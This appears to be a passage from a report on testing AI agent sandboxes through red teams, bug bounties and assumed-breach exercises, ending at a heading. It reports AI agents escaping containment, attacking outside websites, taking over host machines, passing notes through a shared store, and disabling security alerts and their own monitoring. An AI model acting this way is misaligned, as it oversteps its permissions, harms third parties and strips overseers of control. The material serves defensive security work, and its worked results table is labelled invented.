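A red team has to show that it reached its objective, but it must do so without causing the harm a real attacker would. CISA's team sent screenshots to the infrastructure operator's trusted agents to show that it had full control of sensitive systems. To test whether an intruder could steal data, the team tried to send a gigabyte of mock files out of the network. A proxy probably blocked the first attempt, but the team succeeded by sending the files in smaller pieces. It also ran imitation ransomware that encrypted nothing.

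The team reached a dashboard that staff use to monitor physical equipment, but left it alone because little time remained. It did not find a way into the equipment's network. This is some evidence that the client had separated the equipment well, though a long, dedicated search that also failed would have been stronger evidence.

### What the defenders noticed

All three CISA teams started outside the network and took control of a domain controller. How far they got from there varied, as did the defenders' responses.

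| | Infrastructure organisation, 2022 | Federal agency, 2023 | Infrastructure operator (2024 advisory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three months | About eight months, three of them working with the defenders | About three months |
| Way in | Deceptive emails | A known flaw in a web server, and separately a deceptive email | A web shell left on a web server |
| Furthest point | Workstations connected to the two target systems, but neither target | The agency's most sensitive servers and a machine at a partner organisation | Several sensitive systems, but not the equipment network |
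| Detection | None in the covert phase. Later, 3 of 13 deliberate provocations drew a reaction | The security operations centre reported nothing to CISA in the first five months | Much of the activity on Linux servers, mostly after CISA reported the flaw |

After the covert phase, a CISA team usually takes deliberately conspicuous actions to see which ones draw a response. In 2022, one team tried 13 such actions, and ten drew no response, including the creation of a new account with full control of the Windows network. The three that drew a response were a bulk collection of information about users and computers, a well-known malicious file, which the antivirus software removed, and the imitation ransomware, which four employees reported.

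At the federal agency, security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the file from the first deceptive email, but staff did not always review the alerts. A bug in one of the team's programs sent 8 GB of traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring tools did not flag it as abnormal. Some system administrators noticed odd behaviour and investigated it for weeks, but the security operations centre did not know about their work. OpenAI had a similar gap between teams before the July attack. A red team exercise can reveal this kind of fault, which a network scan cannot detect.

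The infrastructure operator's defenders did better. After CISA notified them of the flaw, they searched for intruders and, over several weeks, reduced the team's foothold to four machines. They also noticed a powerful key being used at unusual times, but the team had already used it to reach six sensitive systems. Eventually the trusted agents and the red team agreed that the defenders should watch without blocking, so that the exercise could continue. The results are hard to interpret because the defenders had a warning that a real intruder would not have given them, but later had to let the team carry on.

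### Reporting, replaying and retesting

A good report describes the route in order, with evidence for each step and the condition that made it possible. CISA's reports also list strengths. In 2022, the team found no easily exploitable weakness across more than three million internet addresses, and could not crack any of the passwords for 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use). The organisation ran regular penetration tests and fixed the problems they revealed. Those tests may have concentrated on its outer defences, which would explain why its internal defences were so much weaker, but CISA does not say what the tests covered.

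The testers and defenders then replay the attack together, comparing what the team did with what the logs recorded. At the federal agency this took three months, with weekly discussions. The team withheld details such as filenames and the machines it had used, so that the defenders would develop their own ways to detect the team. Earlier, the defenders had written rules to recognise one of the team's tools. The rules caught several similar files but none of the team's other six toolkits. CISA reports that by the end the defenders responded faster and detected techniques they had previously missed, although CISA was judging its own exercise.

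A retest checks whether a repair works. The infrastructure operator had an alert for new administrator accounts, but somebody had disabled it, so the team's first attempt to create one went unnoticed. After the operator switched the alert back on, the team tried again and the trusted agents sent back a screenshot of the alert. A retest would also have shown immediately that the web server's filter didn't stop the attack. It could also have helped OpenAI check the rebuilt Artifactory, if the testers had tried new routes as well as the ones OpenAI had just closed.

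### Tests on British financial firms

A larger set of results comes from CBEST, a British scheme in which accredited testers attack the live systems of important financial firms. The testers imitate attackers that intelligence specialists think each firm could plausibly face. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of these assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that operate financial markets and payment systems.

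The weaknesses are much like those in CISA's exercises. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak or openly stored passwords, accounts with too many rights, and poor separation between parts of a network. Monitoring tools missed early signs of attack, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. Most of these are misconfigurations or overly broad permissions, which a firm can fix without waiting for a software vendor.

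The assessments recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 each. The Bank does not publish the number that failed, so this figure does not measure how well the firms resisted. It also publishes no detection times or results for individual firms. The firms rated their own use of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers) above target in every area, even though testers exploited weaknesses in how they detected attacks. Knowing about attackers is a different skill from detecting them, but the contrast is still a good reason to test a firm's defences as well as asking the firm to rate them.

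The Bank also wants firms to check that repairs work and reduce their exposure, rather than simply recording that somebody has made them.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (March 2025) announced changes to the company's grants, bug bounties and other security work. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI was also working with SpecterOps on continuous red-teaming of its corporate, cloud and production environments. Continuous testing suits an AI developer better than an annual exercise because the developer's systems change often.

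An announcement made at the start of a partnership cannot include the testers' findings. To judge how much protection the work provides, an outsider would need to know where the testers start, how far they get, how long the defenders take to notice and whether anyone retests the repairs. The outsider would also need to know whether the testers may attack the research systems where OpenAI evaluates its agents, which the word "cloud" may or may not cover. We therefore cannot conclude from the partnership that SpecterOps missed the path through Artifactory, or that it ever had a chance to find it.

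OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of this private. Attackers could use a path that hasn't been fixed, and a company reporting on itself can't be protected by anonymity, as CISA's clients are. But OpenAI could publish combined figures, as the Bank of England does, and improve on the Bank's by including failed attempts and detection times.

SpecterOps has other ties to OpenAI. In June 2026, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined Daybreak, an OpenAI partner programme, to bring OpenAI's technology to its own customers. In August it signed OpenAI's call for collective cyber defence. Its assurance would therefore carry less weight with outsiders than that of a tester with no other business with OpenAI. The ties do not make its testing dishonest, though, and a security firm has a reputation to protect.

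### The limits of a human team

Human red teams run out of time. In 2022, the covert phase of CISA's exercise ended while the team still had a promising plan for reaching one of its two targets. At the other target, the team had been stopped by a request for a second login code and had no time to try a way around it. The longer exercise at the federal agency gave the team time to recover from its dead end and then follow the agency's connections to its partners.

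Longer exercises cost more. Four testers use one person-year of labour in three months and more than two and a half in eight. Even then, they can try only a small fraction of the possible routes. SpecterOps claims that a large organisation may have billions of them. This is a vendor's figure, but it illustrates why people now use AI models to help with the search. The company also suggests that boards track how many dangerous paths their organisation has eliminated. This can show progress, but reducing 1,000 known paths to one still leaves a way through.

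The agreed scope can exclude the connection that matters, especially if another company owns it. A client can avoid this by getting its partners' permission before the exercise starts, or by making testing a condition of the contract. An AI developer that commissions an evaluation environment is in a good position to insist on this.

When a system is too fragile or too important to attack, testers can work on a copy instead, as long as it closely matches the original. An agent's container is fairly easy to copy because operators routinely create and throw away containers. A service that many workloads share is harder to copy. Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic in July 2026, and a red team testing the live service could have disrupted other people's work in the same way. A copy can also lack the old credentials and leftover files that make the real system vulnerable.

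Defenders can learn a red team's habits. Staff at the federal agency were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular techniques, and CISA's team avoided nearly all of their detection rules by using different ones. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between assessments so that they are exposed to a wider range of methods. But a new team has to spend part of its time learning how the system works.

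Full access to documentation can save much of that time. In the 2022 exercise, the team learned from a network diagram on an administrator's workstation which cloud addresses the organisation trusted, but the covert phase ended before it could use this information. If the team had started with the diagram, it might have had most of the three months to try. Documentation would make the exercise a poorer measure of how long an outsider needs to break in, but that matters less for a sandbox, where agents can explore over many runs and leave notes for one another. Documentation could also lead testers to accept the designers' assumptions. A client could guard against this by giving only some testers the documentation at the start, then comparing the routes the two groups find.

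## What does continuous bug-bounty hunting add?

Unlike a red team, which has to stop when its contract ends, a bug bounty stays open, so an outsider can start looking for flaws on any day, including the day after a careless change opens a new path. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) names Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, as the forerunner in 1995. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

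However, bug-bounty hunters can only test systems they can access, and few can access the sandboxes where AI developers train and test their agents.

### From report to payment

Anthropic runs its public bug-bounty programme on HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties for other organisations. The programme's May 2026 rules show the usual steps, the first of which is to set the scope. Hunters may look for vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, but the company does not reward attacks that deceive its staff, overload a service or involve an insider. It also excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker gets a system to install a malicious package in place of a genuine one.

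Breaking into a company's systems without permission is a crime in many countries, so the rules include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith. Anthropic alone decides who has met that condition. A company's safe harbour cannot cover anyone else's systems. If a hunter had followed the route the agents took out of OpenAI in July, a safe harbour from OpenAI would not have protected the hunter inside Hugging Face.

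A hunter who finds a flaw submits steps to reproduce it and a working proof of concept that demonstrates it. Anthropic aims to acknowledge the report within three business days. Staff then check whether the flaw exists, whether it is in scope and how much harm it could do. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, and makes a single payment for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

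The rule on duplicates can leave a hunter with nothing for a real discovery. On 3 April 2026, a researcher named Guan reported a hole in Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because its staff had already found and patched the flaw, according to The Register's *Even Claude agrees*. Guan accepted the timeline but complained that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because its users think they have a boundary.

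Bug bounties usually pay more for more severe flaws. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel ran a contest to break out of the sandbox it sells for running agents' code. Vercel offered $1,000 to $5,000 for a low-severity flaw and $25,000 to $50,000 for a critical one, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026). Vercel reserved the top tier for flaws that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data.

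The company then has to fix the flaw, which can be the slowest step. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) studied the platform Open Bug Bounty and found that it evaluated new reports exceptionally fast but that patches took a long time to arrive. Anthropic asks hunters to keep a flaw secret until it gives them written permission to disclose it.

These rules are better suited to finding single flaws than to tracing long attack routes. Anthropic lets hunters chain vulnerabilities to show what they could lead to, but hunters must not exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it, or compromise anyone else's account. A hunter under these rules who followed the route CISA's red team took through the infrastructure operator would have had to stop at the shared file store, leaving the company to work out the rest of the route itself.

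### Why many hunters find more, and then less

Atefi and colleagues point out that internal teams and hired testers are limited in number and in what they know, while anyone in the world may attack a public product. A bounty lets the defender draw on a large pool of people too. In Atefi and colleagues' study of flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, outside hunters and internal teams tended to discover different types of flaws, so the hunters added to the internal work.

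Vercel ran a more concentrated bounty program after a flaw called React2Shell exposed many websites to attack. It was using a firewall to filter out malicious requests, and it offered $50,000 for each new way past the filter. Ubl reports in *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* that 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid over $1 million for 20 unique findings, updating the firewall 20 times in 48 hours. The researchers found these holes even though Vercel's own engineers had built the firewall and had strong reason to look for them.

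Adding hunters raises the chance that someone finds a given flaw. If each of *n* hunters searches independently and has the same chance *p* of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of *p*.

| Flaw | Chance for each hunter | 1 hunter | 10 hunters | 100 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Hard | 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
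| In a system hunters cannot reach | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same calculation shows why hunting gets less profitable as more hunters search. Suppose a system has ten easy flaws and ten hard ones, hunters search one after another, and the company pays only the first person to find each flaw. The first hunter earns 2.1 payments on average, and the eleventh earns about 0.3 because earlier hunters have probably found most of the easy flaws. To give the eleventh hunter the same expected income as the first, the company would have to pay about seven times as much per flaw.

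Maillart and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in real bug-bounty programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* The title refers to programmer Eric Raymond's claim that, with enough people looking, every bug will be easy for someone to find. They concluded that a hunter's probability of finding further bugs in a programme falls so quickly that higher rewards can hardly make up for it, so hunters have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes. They also cite a 1989 result that the time needed to make software reliable is inversely proportional to the acceptable failure rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth would take ten times as long.

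Evidence from two large platforms fits this account. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) analysed public data from HackerOne and from Wooyun, a Chinese platform. They found large and growing communities of hunters on both, but reports of web vulnerabilities were falling at a considerable number of the organisations on HackerOne. Easy flaws may have been running out there, or hunters may have lost interest, and report counts alone don't show which. In a regression on the HackerOne data, organisations that offered more money received significantly more reports. This is only a correlation, since companies that pay well may also have more software to attack.

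Atefi and colleagues argue that a bug report adds little security if the company's own staff would have found the flaw before an attacker did, or if no attacker would ever have found it. Two programmes that each pay for 100 flaws could therefore prevent very different amounts of harm.

The arithmetic above also assumes that hunters work independently, and many don't. The study of Open Bug Bounty found that some hunters were far more productive than others, and linked this to differences in knowledge and to automated tools. If 100 hunters all ran the same tool or relied on the same AI model, they would mostly find the same flaws and submit duplicates. Statisticians can use duplicates to estimate how many flaws remain.

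### Bounties for breaking isolation

In some bounties, the hunter starts almost exactly where an agent does, able to run code inside an isolated environment. Google's kernelCTF is a good match for an agent in a container. Contestants connect to a machine as an ordinary user and must exploit a Linux kernel flaw to steal a hidden flag. A container shares its host's kernel, so such a flaw may also let an agent escape its container.

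Under its published rules, Google pays $21,337 to the first person who breaks a given version of the latest long-term kernel. It adds $10,000 if the attack works in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if it works without a kernel feature that operators can switch off for ordinary users, and $20,000 if it uses a zero-day, for a maximum of $71,337. For breaking a second target, which runs the operating system on which Google hosts customers' containers, Google pays $21,000, or $10,500 if the attack needs either of two optional kernel features. The third target tests experimental defences.

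The rules name old kernel versions, so some of these sums may have changed. The lower payment for the second target apparently still applied in spring 2026, when the security firm Nebusec described winning $10,500 (*From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF*, 2026).

Google also lets hunters prove a discovery without revealing it. A hunter with a zero-day submits the stolen flag and a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack program, then has seven days to report the flaw to the kernel's developers. Google learns the details only after a patch is out, and can then use the fingerprint to confirm that the hunter had the program when submitting the flag. Google replaces the latest kernel with a newer one every two to four weeks, which gives hunters a reason to come back.

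Winners must eventually publish their attack programs, and Google recommends waiting 30 days after the flaw becomes public. Defenders can then learn from the technique, but attackers can adapt it for unpatched machines, as OpenAI's agents did with a published exploit on 19 July. Operators therefore have to install the patches promptly.

Breaking out of a virtual machine pays more. Google's kvmCTF covers KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and SecurityWeek lists a reward of $250,000 for a full escape. Partial successes earn $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in memory and $50,000 for the ability to read anywhere. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google pays up to $250,000 for a full-chain attack on its Chrome browser and offers a bonus of the same size for getting past MiraclePtr, one of Chrome's memory defences. A separate contest, v8CTF, covers V8, the engine that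 runs websites' JavaScript in Chrome. SecurityWeek reported that the contest's 2023 rules offered $10,000 for each valid exploit.

| Programme | What the hunter must do | Top payment |
|---|---|---|
| kernelCTF | Exploit the Linux kernel from an ordinary account | $71,337 |
| kvmCTF | Escape from a virtual machine to its host | $250,000 |
| Chrome | Complete a full-chain attack on the browser | $250,000, before special bonuses |
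| v8CTF (2023 rules) | Exploit Chrome's JavaScript engine | $10,000 |
| Vercel Sandbox (August 2026) | Escape the virtual machine or defeat the network firewall | $50,000 |
| 0DIN | Escape the sandbox in which an AI model runs code | $2,500 |

0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in many developers' AI models, pays $2,500 for a sandbox escape, a hundredth of what kvmCTF pays for a virtual machine escape. The two escapes are not equivalent, since escaping a virtual machine may expose every customer on the same host. Even so, a skilled hunter has little reason to spend months pursuing $2,500, so an unclaimed prize is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure.

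Most of these contests cover the kernel or the virtual machine, whereas the July escape at OpenAI went through the network. Vercel designed its August contest with this in mind, arguing that an agent does not need to break out of its virtual machine if the designers have overlooked a single network path. The contest had a $1 million pool and ran for up to two weeks. Hunters could earn money for escaping onto the host or getting past the firewall to a forbidden destination. Reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox also counted, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*.

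A bug bounty can expose flaws in a sandbox quickly. In April 2026, the software company Pydantic offered a reward to anyone who could break Monty, its tool for running AI-written Python code directly on a host. Hackers succeeded within 48 hours. Pydantic patched the flaws, audited the code again and doubled the reward to $10,000 for a second round, according to its *Hack Monty 2*.

AI developers' tools have also become targets at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate zero-days on stage. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the organisers awarded $908,750 for 39 zero-days in the first two days of the May 2026 event. *Microsoft Edge, Windows 11 and AI Tools Fall at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (VPNCentral, 2026) reports another $389,500 for eight zero-days on the last day, bringing the total to about $1.3 million for 47. That day, researchers successfully attacked OpenAI's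 Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and ESXi, a widely used system for running virtual machines, among other targets.

When somebody finds a flaw in Linux or ESXi, everyone who installs the patch gets the fix. But a public contest can't reveal a setting specific to one company's network, such as OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential.

### What the AI developers pay for

OpenAI has run a security bug bounty since April 2023. The program initially paid up to $20,000, and its scope included ChatGPT and the API, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. By March 2025, when OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000, it had rewarded 209 reports, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later the total was 409, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program to Address AI Abuse Risks*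 (2026). The rate therefore rose from about nine rewarded reports a month to about 17. Higher payments may have contributed, but OpenAI had also launched more products, and hunters had better AI tools.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards again. It now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). For medium, high and critical flaws, the midpoint of the reward range more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing new features, where easy flaws are most likely to remain. Anthropic does the opposite for previews and test versions, treating them as non-core products for their first month.

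OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 25 March 2026, pays for reports of harmful behaviour that may not involve a conventional security flaw. For example, an attacker might plant text that hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak private information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Hunters can also report an agent that takes a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or some other action that could plausibly cause material harm. The top reward at launch was $7,500, according to Quinn in the news site DIGIT.

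A 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it would be far too high for finding unintended paths. The attacks on outsiders during AISI's tests, for example, occurred in only about 8% of runs. A developer that starts thousands of runs has to worry about behaviour much rarer than that.

Neither company's rules make clear whether a hunter may test the environments in which it trains and evaluates models. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers its products, while its security bounty rewards flaws in "our infrastructure and products", which could include research systems. Anthropic's programme covers "our infrastructure and code", which is just as broad, and its rules mention neither training nor evaluation. The programme excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks, in which a user prompts a model to bypass its safeguards.

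In practice the wording makes little difference, because an outsider has no account on the research network and no shell in a training container. A hunter would first have to break into the company, and the rules on minimal exploitation would then require them to stop. A hunter might still find a research server that someone exposed to the internet by mistake.

Outsiders can reach the sandboxes in AI products, such as the one where ChatGPT runs Python code for its users, and these are worth testing. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quotes a rule that running code inside this sandbox does not count as a flaw, since the product is meant to do that. A hunter who claims to have escaped must show output from a command that identifies the machine. This bounty tests the same kind of boundary that surrounds an agent, but a lack of escapes there would be weak evidence about the security of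 a research sandbox with a different package proxy and network rules.

A third party's test environment may fall outside every company's bug bounty. On 29 July 2026, the evaluation company Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a misconfigured hacking test. One model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of its fictional target. Anthropic had the same kind of accident with an environment a partner had built. A bounty limited to the AI developer's own systems would not have paid anyone to look for flaws in these environments.

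### Letting hunters inside

A developer could invite a small group of hunters and give them access that the public doesn't have. Google already holds invitation-only events called bugSWAT.

| Event (2025) | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Tokyo | More than 70 | More than $400,000 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale | 130 | $1.6 million |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 |
| Mexico City | 107 | $566,000 |

Google paid about $2.9 million for the four events, roughly a sixth of what it paid in the year. It paid about $12,000 per report at the cloud event and around $5,000 at the others, so the cloud hunters probably found more serious flaws, though Google may also pay more for cloud flaws. Google chose the hunters, so these results don't show what hunters at an event open to anyone would have found in the same time.

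AI developers have used invited hunters too, mostly to test models. Anthropic once gave participants access to an unreleased safety system in a controlled environment. OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme that pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer all of the programme's biological-safety questions. Both companies therefore know how to select outsiders and let them test sensitive systems. In November 2026 OpenAI also announced a security sprint with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

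For infrastructure, the developer could build a replica of the research network, fill it with invented data and give each hunter the same kind of container an ordinary agent gets. The developer could then pay hunters for breaking any invariant, for example $50,000 for getting a message to an outside server. Hunters could follow a route to its end without touching customers' files, and the developer would not have to let strangers onto the real network. However, the replica could lack the original's leftover files, and someone would have to update it whenever the original changed.

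Some developers may prefer to keep the search in-house. OpenAI used its own models and more than 250 people in a recent search for flaws across the company, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. Its staff can see far more of its systems than a bounty hunter can, but they are more likely to share the assumptions of the engineers who built them.

### AI-generated reports

Language models have made it easy to write a bug report, including a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Bounty programmes had to reject many reports even before language models were available. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counted over 140 reports on the company's generative AI products. About one in six led to a fix, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties.

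The volunteers who maintain curl, a program that transfers data for a lot of other software, fared much worse than Google. Fewer than 5% of their reports were legitimate, according to *AI bug bounty in 2026* (2026). They had to read more than 20 reports to find a legitimate one, whereas Google's staff read about six for each one that leads to a fix. The volunteers stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026 and returned to HackerOne on 25 February without offering rewards. Ending the payments removed the reason to send junk, but also one reason for skilled hunters to look at curl.

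Larger companies have kept paying but ask for more proof. Google's open-source programme began requiring stronger evidence in March 2026 because many AI-generated reports described made-up ways to trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that the programme later paused submissions about Google's own products. For Chrome, Google now wants short reports with a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the flaw), according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026). Some individual Chrome payments have fallen, but Google expects its total payments to rise in 2026.

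Anthropic may close unverified reports written by AI, and OpenAI multiplies the reward for a good report. Apple has limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once, according to Ticong's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (2026). Researchers who reach the limit reportedly wait 30 days before filing again. A cap protects reviewers, but it could delay a hunter who has found many real flaws. HackerOne is working on ways to filter out noise early, co-founder Michiel Prins told Help Net Security for *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

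KernelCTF requires hunters to steal a flag, which they can't do with an invented flaw. A bounty on an agent's sandbox could work the same way if the developer put a secret value on an outside server and paid anyone who retrieved it from inside the sandbox. Retrieving the value would show that the path was real, though reviewers would still have to work out how the hunter did it.

Good AI-assisted reports cause a different problem, which is that people can find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Nebusec says its AI system has found more than 300 bugs in the Linux kernel and earned over $100,000 in bounties. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, stopped taking new reports on 27 March 2026 because maintainers couldn't keep up. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, then lost the funding for its own bounty program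 and paused it in April.

Anthropic (2026) has found possible vulnerabilities faster than people have reviewed and patched them. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings. It had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, including 3,225 that no outside firm had checked. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087, or about 12%.

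Some of these flaws were in software that sandboxes depend on. One affected Firecracker, which provides the virtual machines for Vercel's sandbox, and another affected runc, which many systems use to start containers. Operators can patch such flaws once maintainers release fixes. Until then, anyone running agents has to assume that some parts of the sandbox contain reported but unfixed flaws.

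## How can an exercise mimic an agent that has too much access?

If part of a sandbox may already be broken, testers can run an assumed-breach exercise, in which the client gives them a foothold so they don't have to break in. To mimic an AI agent, the tester starts with the same shell, credentials, tools and network connections as the agent. The organisers then add an advantage that an agent might gain by accident or by attack, such as an old administrator token, and see how far the tester gets with it.

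### Where the method came from

Microsoft described the approach in a November 2014 white paper on how it attacked its own cloud services. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014), the post announcing the paper, calls the strategy "Assume Breach" and says the company had followed it for many years. Microsoft said it did so because intruders were getting into many other organisations despite those organisations' defences, not because its own services had been breached. It therefore limits its trust in every application, service, account and network, including its own, by treating each as already compromised. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, suggested that customers also consider shifting some of their effort from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to them.

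Microsoft employs a full-time red team that attacks its live systems without warning the engineers who run them. A separate blue team defends those systems and has to treat each attack as real. Afterwards the teams tell each other everything they did. The red team does not deliberately target customers' data.

The method also has roots in insider-threat emulation, in which the tester plays a disloyal employee. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* reports that John Walton, who managed security for Office 365, told a conference in Sydney that sophisticated insider attacks were a reason to assume a breach. An agent resembles an insider because it starts behind the outer defences with valid credentials. But security researchers usually picture the insider as someone who works alone, knows the system well and is afraid of being caught. An agent may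 know nothing about the system at first, can run as thousands of copies and has no job to lose. A tester who imitated an insider too closely would therefore be much quieter than the agents at OpenAI were.

### Choosing the starting states

The tester should first work with exactly what an ordinary agent gets, ideally in a container that the operator's own software created. This gives the organisers a baseline. They then reset the environment and add one advantage at a time, so that if the tester reaches something new, they know which advantage made it possible.

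The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends working out in advance how agents could misuse their tools, permissions and network access. This is a sensible way to choose which advantages to give a tester, and past incidents can also guide the choice. A writable shared store let OpenAI's agents exchange notes, and an open network route let models attack real companies from tests built by Irregular and by Anthropic's partner. Agents at OpenAI also took over the virtual machine that hosted their container, so it is reasonable to give a tester control of the host. A forgotten administrator token that still works is a common enough mistake to include.

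If the organisers add advantages one at a time, they won't test combinations. Four advantages make six pairs, and 16 subsets in total, including the empty one. Few clients will pay to test all 16, but they could test a pair likely to occur together, such as a stale token and a writable store on the same server.

The organisers must also choose whether to test the live system or a copy. After pausing frontier training on 20 September 2026, OpenAI set AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agents attacked isolated copies of the infrastructure and had its code and configuration details. Using a copy protects other people's work, but no staff are on call for it, so the exercise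 can't show how quickly they would notice an attack. Testers could search for routes on the copy and then repeat the successful ones harmlessly on the live system, without warning the staff on duty.

### A worked exercise for a coding agent

Suppose a company uses agents to fix bugs in its software. Each agent works in a container inside its own virtual machine, and several of these machines share a host. Each agent can change its own branch of the code and download packages through a proxy. Agents can read a shared build cache, which stores partly built software to save time, but they can't write to it. A separate release service builds the finished product and signs it with a key so customers' computers will accept it.

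The company wants to protect four things:

- **An outside server**, which stands for the internet. No agent should be able to send it a message.
- **Another agent's files**, which no other agent should be able to read or change.
- **The release key**, which no agent should be able to use.
- **The activity log**, which should record every command an agent runs.

The log belongs on the list because coding agents sometimes edit their monitoring software. In early October 2026, one OpenAI agent switched off alerts to the security team during an ordinary programming task and another removed its own monitoring module, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. OpenAI found that both had interpreted routine instructions as permission to do so.

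Two testers spend two days on each of five starting states, for a total of 20 person-days. The defenders have no warning, and the organisers ask them to watch without blocking once they notice something. The results below are invented. "Yes" means the tester reached the asset and is followed by the number of steps, while "No" is followed by the control that stopped the tester. The time runs from the tester's first unauthorised action to the first alert that a person reads.

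| Starting state | Outside server | Another agent's files | Release key | Activity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | No: proxy's allowlist. 6 min | No: virtual machine. No alert | No: login check. 15 min | No: write-once storage. No alert |
| With a stale administrator token for the proxy | Yes: 2 steps. 3 hours | Yes: 3 steps. No alert | No: login check. 15 min | No: write-once storage. No alert |
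| With write access to the build cache | No: proxy's allowlist. 6 min | Yes: 2 steps. No alert | Yes: 3 steps. 26 hours | No: write-once storage. No alert |
| With an open network route | Yes: 1 step. 4 min | No: virtual machine. No alert | No: login check. 15 min | No: write-once storage. No alert |
| With control of the host | No: network firewall. 2 min | Yes: 1 step. No alert | Unfinished after 2 steps. No alert | Yes: 1 step. 9 min |

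Results need a separate "Unfinished" label because the company learns much less when the red team runs out of time than when a working control stops it. In CISA's 2022 exercise, a login check kept the team out of one target, and the team failed to reach the other only because it ran out of time. Marking both as "No" in a table would have hidden that difference.

### Reading the blast radius

The blast radius of an advantage is whatever the tester reached with it that the ordinary agent could not. Here the ordinary agent reached nothing, so each later row shows the full blast radius. The stale token, control of the host, and write access to the build cache each exposed two assets, so counting the "Yes" cells does not show which advantage is most serious. The stale token exposed the internet and other agents' files. One of the assets exposed by write access to the build cache was the release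 key. An attacker who can use that key can send altered software to every customer, so the cache deserves attention before the host.

Reading down a column shows how much the company depends on one control. The login check accounts for every "No" in the release key's column. If somebody misconfigures that check, the key could lose its protection in three starting states at once, so the next exercise should give the tester a way past it.

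Testers can also use the table to find repairs that close several routes. In three of the seven "Yes" cells, the tester altered a shared file that another agent or the release service then ran. If those programs ran only files with valid signatures, all three routes would probably close. The testers would then need to repeat the rows, since the repair might open a new route or fail to close an old one.

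A security textbook from the publisher Packt recommends that red teams record the mean time to compromise, measured from the start of the attack to the target's compromise. An assumed-breach exercise skips the break-in, so its times will look shorter than those from an ordinary red-team exercise, and the two aren't comparable. Average detection times can also make defenders look faster than they were if they leave out attacks that raised no alert. The defenders noticed four of the seven successful attacks in the table, with a median detection time of about an hour and a half. If the company counts the three unnoticed attacks as slower than any of the others, the median becomes 26 hours.

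A full record of an exercise would include the time to containment as well as detection, because an alert doesn't stop an agent. When an OpenAI model reached the internet through a DNS resolver on 20 September 2026, staff received an alert in under 12 minutes and a reviewer picked it up three minutes later, according to Clubic. The automatic shutdown failed, Diario TI reports, and somebody stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

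Nobody received an alert when the testers' attacks on the virtual machine failed. An agent could keep trying to cross the same boundary in every run for months, and the company would learn about it only if the agent succeeded.

### Permissions granted and permissions used

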